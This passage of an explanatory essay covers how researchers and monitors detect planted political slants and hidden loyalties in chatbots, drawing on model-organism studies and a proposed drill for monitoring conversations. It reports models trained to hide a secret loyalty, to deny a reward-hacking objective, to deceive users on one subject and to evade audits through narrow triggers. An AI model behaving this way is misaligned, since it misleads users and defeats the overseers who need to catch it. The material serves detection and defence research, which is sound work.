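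Public replies matter less to the July case. Willison used a paid account in the Grok app, and he saw the search for Musk's posts because the app displayed Grok's steps. He could also share a link to the whole exchange. If xAI had hidden those steps, he would have seen only the one-word answer, "Israel".

Finding the slant would then have required many questions. Suppose an investigator picks 20 issues on which Musk has taken a side and other chatbots agree with him half of the time. If Grok were no more likely than they are to agree with him, it would do so on 16 or more issues only about 6 times in 1,000. A result that high could still come from a general lean to the right, so the most useful issues would be those on which Musk disagrees with his political allies.

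If Grok had given these answers only in private chats, the May incident would probably still have come out, because an answer about baseball that turns into a lecture on farm attacks is odd enough to share. A subtler edit to the prompt might have gone unnoticed. If the prompt had told Grok to present the genocide claim as a serious debate only when users asked about South Africa, every answer would have been on topic, and no user would have seen anyone else's. As Sadeghi points out, private chats leave no post to flag and no engagement figures to analyse.

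Outside audits would also have had little chance of catching xAI's May prompt edit. An audit that runs once every two weeks has about a 2 percent chance of falling within a six-hour change. Hourly test questions would catch it, but only if they were asked through the product and included one about South Africa. xAI could have found the edit in its records of prompt changes if somebody had checked them. Whoever made the edit had already got past the company's review, so it would be safer to keep such records where the people who can edit the prompt cannot alter them.

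## Testing detection on models trained to mislead

If a monitor has never raised an alarm, there may have been nothing to find, or the monitor may have missed it. Finding out requires testing the monitor on cases where the right answer is known. Commercial chatbots supply few of these, because an auditor can't count the slants she misses. Researchers therefore deliberately give models a known fault and count how often a detection method finds it. These models are called model organisms, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study.

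### A hidden loyalty to one politician

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger tested audits on three sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5, each secretly loyal to the same unnamed politician. When a user held extreme views that would help this politician if acted on, the models encouraged action in about 70 percent of test conversations. They did so in at most 2.5 percent of similar conversations without such views, and in at most 1 percent where the extreme views favoured a different politician.

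The auditors used five techniques, including asking the model directly about its loyalties and writing the start of an answer for it to finish. Each technique produced 30 replies per model, and the researchers repeated the audit with different amounts of advance knowledge.

| What the auditors knew | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
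| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The condition that activates the loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The politician, but not the condition | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

Each percentage is the share of 150 replies that revealed the loyalty. For auditors who knew only the politician's name, the most successful technique was asking the middle-sized model directly, which worked in 5 of 30 replies (17 percent). Knowing only the condition did not help. This is a reason for someone investigating a suspected campaign to start with a list of actors who might benefit. However, a true rate of about 2 percent could still produce no revealing replies in 150, so a more patient auditor might have succeeded.

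A judge model screened the replies, and the researchers then read those it flagged. Only 71 of the 106 flags were correct, partly because models invent loyalties under this kind of questioning. An audit that relied on the judge alone would have reported several loyalties that did not exist. Because the researchers read only the flagged replies, they could not find any real admissions that the judge had missed.

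### Swapping in other politicians

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds long conversations with a model in many scenarios. Petri never triggered the loyalty in any of the three models when it wasn't given the politician's name. When it was given both the name and the condition, people who read the transcripts saw the behaviour in 40 to 50 percent of conversations, depending on the model's size. But they also saw loyal-looking replies in 70 percent of conversations with the original version of the smallest model, which had no planted loyalty, compared with 40 percent for the trained version. An auditor who compared only these two numbers would have wrongly concluded that the original model was the one with the planted loyalty.

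Matched controls can help. The researchers repeated the audit of the middle-sized model with the names of four other politicians in place of the right one. Three of Petri's four scores were clearly higher for the right politician. The five simpler techniques found a loyalty to him in 18 percent of replies, compared with 4 to 8 percent for the others. With only 50 replies per politician, the gap between him and any single alternative could be chance, but Petri's scores show the same pattern. When Petri was given the name but not the condition, the comparison was uninformative because the model hardly ever showed the behaviour.

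The swap is therefore better at confirming a suspicion than at producing one. An auditor with 200 possible beneficiaries and 50 possible conditions would have 10,000 combinations to test, which would take 200,000 conversations at the study's 20 per combination. She would first have to rank the candidates, perhaps by who could have had access to the training process.

### Why ordinary conversations barely changed

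On everyday chats, the trained models were almost identical to the originals. Lamerton and Roger compared the probabilities that the two versions gave to each possible next token and found an average difference below 0.005 nats (a unit of information) per token. For a choice between two equally likely words, that is smaller than the difference made by raising one word's probability from 50 to 55 percent.

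The researchers had aimed for this result, and everyday chats rarely contain both extreme views and the politician needed to activate the loyalty. Rare changes also have little effect on an average. If one token in 10,000 came from a conversation that activated the loyalty, and the two versions differed there by 5 nats, which is a very large difference, the average would rise by only 0.0005 nats. A developer who confirms that an update has not changed average behaviour therefore learns very little about rare behaviour.

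Checking the training data worked better. The researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5 random samples of 100 conversations from three sets of training data and asked it to rate how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5.

| Harmful share of the training data | Harmful conversations expected in the sample | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, really harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 |
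| 6.25% | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The study does not report how many harmful conversations received lower ratings. Going by the expected numbers, the check gave its top rating to roughly 9 of 22 harmful conversations. Lamerton and Roger argue that a single correct flag is enough to start an investigation, and for these data they are right. Even if only a third of the top ratings are correct, a person who reads ten top-rated conversations has a 98 percent chance of finding at least one that is harmful. But the harmful conversations encouraged political violence, which a judge model can recognise as concerning without being told what to look for. The same model might well give a 1 to a calm, false paragraph about a petition in Taiwan.

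These models also behave very differently from a model running a misinformation campaign. They urged a few angry users towards extreme acts and did not spread false claims to the public. A campaign has to mislead many people who ask ordinary questions, so it cannot be confined to so few conversations. The study is strong evidence that an auditor can miss a narrow secret loyalty, but much weaker evidence that an auditor would miss a slant in one in ten answers about an election.

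### A blind audit with four teams

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the experiment, mentioned earlier, in which teams searched for a planted goal. The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to seek high scores from a reward model, a program that grades answers during training. Researchers had trained it on claims that reward models make 52 particular mistakes, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, and it tried to exploit them. It also denied having this aim.

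Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. After they had explored freely for a while, Anthropic told them one of the model's 52 habits and asked them to explain it and list the others with the same cause. An investigator who notices one odd falsehood about Taiwan has a similar task, because she wants to know what else the model gets wrong for the same reason.

Three of the four teams succeeded. All three had the training data, and they made their breakthrough when they found the few documents that described the supposed mistakes of reward models. The fourth team, which had no access to the data, failed. On the fastest team, one researcher found the documents in 90 minutes. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into concepts people can recognise, to look for concepts related to badly behaved AI.

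This success astonished Anthropic at first, but an ordinary search of the training data for text about misbehaving AI found the same documents. The autoencoder was more useful when the researchers started from a symptom, such as chocolate in an omelette recipe. Searching the data for such a recipe just returned recipes. When the researchers examined the model's activations while it wrote the recipe, they found concepts about reward models. By switching these concepts on and off, they showed that the concepts caused the model to add the chocolate.

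Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from one model and four teams, and points out that a real fault may not have a small set of documents that explains it. The second caveat matters a great deal for slant, because no single document reveals a slant that a model absorbed from millions of state media articles, even though an insider who plants a loyalty may leave a small set of explanatory documents behind.

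### Audits of many planted faults

Testing on one model can't show whether a detection method works in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models covering 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions and scepticism about AI regulation. Most of the difficulty is deliberate, because the researchers trained the models not to confess. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model with a choice of tools and then wrote ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded if any guess was right, and the researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

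The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs when it could only chat with the suspect model. The best tool, which had a second model write many varied pieces of text for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58 percent. Tools that examine the model's internals did worse than that, and some tools lowered the agent's success rate. For instance, when the agent received a ready-made set of Petri transcripts, it spent much of its time on possible problems that Petri had flagged and asked fewer questions of its own. It could also misread the evidence it had.

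Success rates varied widely between models. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest. The two groups had the same 14 behaviours but were trained differently. On the hardest group, nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than the chat window alone. A developer who had tested a tool only on the easiest group would have overestimated its reliability.

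In one of the 14 behaviours, the model gives nothing but praise to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. But when it used a tool that had the model write the user's side of conversations, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent followed this hint. With the tool, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. This is encouraging for detecting a slant that reaches only some users, because the agent did not have to guess the group in advance.

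Giving the agent ten guesses is generous, because one correct guess counts as a success even if the other nine are wrong, whereas a public accusation allows only one guess. Every model tested was also trained to mislead, so the scores don't measure how often the agent would wrongly accuse a model that wasn't.

In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) use the model as it was before the suspect training, which a developer often has and an outsider usually doesn't. They gave small models a hidden preference for either Fanta or owls, which appeared only when a user raised the subject. Their method trains a small add-on to make the original model imitate the suspect one. The add-on is too small to copy every difference, so it mainly copies the most consistent one. This exaggerates the preference enough that it shows up in unrelated conversations.

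| Hidden preference | Auditor | Success on the suspect model | Success with the add-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanta | Petri | 33% | 100% |
| Fanta | AuditBench's agent | 17% | 67% |
| Owls | Petri | 37% | 70% |
| Owls | AuditBench's agent | 13% | 30% |

Each percentage comes from 30 sessions, and the researchers had told Petri to look for preferences of this general kind. Larger add-ons learned the preference too but helped the auditors much less. The result suggests that a tiny average difference on unrelated text, like the one in Lamerton and Roger's models, may still contain a usable signal, although nobody seems to have tried the method on those models. The method can't reveal a slant that the original model already had, so it is better suited to cases where an insider or supplier is suspected than to cases where the slant came from the first round of training.

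Running more sessions doesn't by itself make up for a 33 percent success rate, because the auditor doesn't know which session succeeded. Five sessions would give her an 86 percent chance of at least one success, but if each failed session reports a different imaginary preference, she can't tell which preference is real. Talaei and colleagues reject counting at least one success across several sessions for the same reason.

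A bias planted through a prompt may be easier to detect than one planted through training. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports a test in which a prompt told models to let a certain factor influence their decisions without mentioning it in their written reasoning. An automated search for such factors detected 34 of 40 and correctly identified the direction of influence for all 34. With only 40 cases, the true detection rate could be between about 71 and 93 percent. Even a 71 percent rate would be useful against an operator who slants a product through its system prompt.

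### Models that mislead on one subject

Researchers knew before ChatGPT that a language model could be slanted on just one subject. In *Spinning Language Models* (2022), Eugene Bagdasaryan and Vitaly Shmatikov described models that summarized most texts normally but put a positive or negative spin on any text that mentioned a chosen name. This "model spinning" hardly changed the models' scores on the usual measures of summary quality. To detect it, they proposed listing names that an attacker might choose and testing whether the model treated texts containing any of them differently, which is effectively a matched control.

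Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025), in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, showed the same pattern with false answers. They tested versions of four models from 2024, and each version misled users on one subject (geography, history, science, music or films). They counted an answer as deceptive if it was wrong and the original model had answered the same question correctly.

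| Model | Deceptive answers on the chosen subject | Deceptive answers on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 91.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.2% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 45.3% | 4.4% |

This deception would barely change a general accuracy score. Suppose ten questions on a 1,000-question test concern the subject on which GPT-4o misleads. The model would get about six more questions wrong, which would lower its score by 0.6 percentage points. If it normally gets 90 percent right, that drop is smaller than the score's standard error of nearly one point. But six or seven of its ten answers on that subject would be wrong. A developer should therefore report accuracy by narrow subject, because a single score for politics would hide a problem confined to Taiwan.

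The experiment is a limited model of a misinformation campaign. The questions were neutral trivia, so the wrong answers favoured nobody, and a monitor that checks which side errors favour would find no slant. The models had also learned to answer in a clipped style, which could have made users suspicious. Vaugrante and colleagues did not measure whether people would have believed the answers.

In a separate experiment, the researchers told ordinary models to deceive and then asked each question again later in the same conversation. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 deceived the user in 80 to 99 percent of their first answers, depending on the model and where the instruction was placed, but in only 7 to 8 percent of their second answers. Asking twice would therefore have exposed these two models, but not OpenAI's o1, which still deceived the user in 91 percent of its second answers.

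### A drill for a conversation monitor

In all of these tests, auditors question a model. A developer that monitors real conversations also needs to know whether its monitor would detect a campaign in them. It can test this with a drill, much as a company tests its staff with fake phishing emails.

The developer copies some old conversations into a test log that no user will see. Somebody outside the monitoring team then adds slanted claims to a known share of the answers, perhaps with the help of a model organism (a model trained to mislead), and keeps a list of the claims. That person should also have the model's version from before that training rewrite some other answers without any slant, because otherwise the monitor may only be detecting an unfamiliar writing style. The monitoring team should not know the topic, the favoured side or the starting date. The test measures recall (the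 share of planted claims that the monitor finds) and the time until the alarm.

Suppose the log contains 20,000 conversations about Taiwanese politics, with 200 ordinary errors in favour of Beijing and 200 in favour of Taipei. The monitor finds 80 percent of all errors, planted or not. It uses the running score described earlier, with multipliers of 1.3 and 0.7, and raises an alarm when the score reaches 1,000. The tester prepares four copies of the log.

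| Answers with a planted claim | Planted claims found | All errors found, Beijing / Taipei | Typical time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 160 / 160 | No alarm |
| 0.1% | 16 of 20 | 176 / 160 | No alarm |
| 1% | 160 of 200 | 320 / 160 | 5,100 conversations |
| 10% | 1,600 of 2,000 | 1,760 / 160 | 340 conversations |

Recall is 80 percent in all three copies with planted claims, but the monitor misses the campaign in the 0.1 percent copy. A team that reported only recall would not discover this miss. The planted claims in that copy are too few to tilt the balance, and the score tends to shrink. Detecting the campaign would take about 360,000 conversations, even with multipliers chosen to match that exact tilt. Whether that is acceptable depends on the smallest slant the developer has decided it must catch.

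The table assumes that the slant begins with the first conversation. If 5,000 clean conversations come first, an alarm at 1 percent prevalence takes about 7,900 conversations after the slant begins, instead of 5,100. The tester should therefore vary when the slant begins, which would also show whether a remedy such as the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure works in practice.

Next, the tester narrows the target to 2 percent of the users and plants claims in 10 percent of the answers they get. The monitor finds 32 of the 40 claims planted in 20,000 conversations. It now has 192 errors for Beijing and 160 for Taipei, too even a split to trigger the alarm. A separate score for the targeted group would trigger it after about 340 of that group's conversations, or 17,000 in the whole log. But the developer doesn't know which group to watch. If it keeps scores for 100 groups and raises the threshold to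 100,000 to limit false alarms, it needs about 28,000 conversations, more than the log contains. The developer could watch fewer groups or sample the small ones at a higher rate, as *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) advises for reading transcripts.

The tester should also repeat the drill with claims that favour Taipei and the score reversed. If the monitor takes twice as long to detect those claims, its judge model probably treats the two sides differently, and its reports on real conversations will be biased too. She should then repeat each version with different conversations. Even if the alarm goes off in all 20 of 20 runs, the monitor could still miss about one such campaign in seven.

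### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

A planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues raise this objection about their own models, citing evidence that narrow extra training changes a small and recognisable part of a model's internals, whereas a natural fault might be spread more widely. Planting can also have side effects. The models that Vaugrante and colleagues trained on misleading trivia became noticeably more toxic on unrelated subjects, and a detector might react to the toxicity rather than to the deception. A mistake in the training data for AuditBench caused some of the models to write the user's next message as well as their own. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments. If they had missed the mistake, a detector might have picked up the extra messages instead of the planted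 fault.

There are equally good reasons to expect planted faults to be harder to find than natural ones. The researchers trained their models not to confess. A chatbot that picked up a government's tone from state newspapers has had no such training, and may reveal its slant to a user who repeats the right question. The faults in Lamerton and Roger's models also appear under conditions that almost no user would meet, while a natural slant probably affects whole topics or languages.

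Which argument is stronger depends on the detection method. The objection is most serious for methods that look inside a model or compare it with an earlier version, because how a fault was introduced affects what it looks like there. It matters less for a monitor that reads conversations, which can't tell a planted falsehood from a natural one if both have the same wording and reach the same users. To test such a monitor, the tester needs to make the planted answers realistic, and she can borrow the wording of errors that chatbots have made.

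A developer also learns more from a monitor's failures than from its successes. If a monitor misses a crude planted slant, the developer has good reason to distrust it, whatever natural slants look like. Catching the slant shows only that the monitor works on one kind of fault. The gap between 51 and 22 percent in AuditBench suggests that such a result may be a poor guide to other kinds, so the developer should use model organisms from several sources.

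As a second check, a developer could replay real incidents and see whether its monitor reacts. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* discusses a deployed model's habit of consulting one person's views (evidently the Grok case) alongside loyalties that researchers planted. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that public transcripts can prove that something happened but not how often. Real incidents can therefore show whether a monitor recognises a slant, though measuring recall requires planted ones, whose prevalence is known.

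### What nobody seems to have tested

No published study appears to have tested a monitor on a large log of conversations with model organisms. The auditors in the studies above questioned a suspect model or examined its training data and internals. Neither they nor the judge models that Srivastav and colleagues tested had to find a slant in thousands of conversations that other people had started. Anthropic's test of Clio checked only whether it could identify topics. Forethought says researchers still need to measure how well existing defences work against secret loyalties.

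Much of the material for such a test is already public. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models, including the ones slanted towards Russia. A university group could have simulated users ask one of these about foreign policy, mix the conversations with a much larger number from the original model, and find the smallest share of slanted conversations that the monitor can still detect. Simulated users would ask tidier questions than real ones, so a developer would still have to repeat the test on its own logs.
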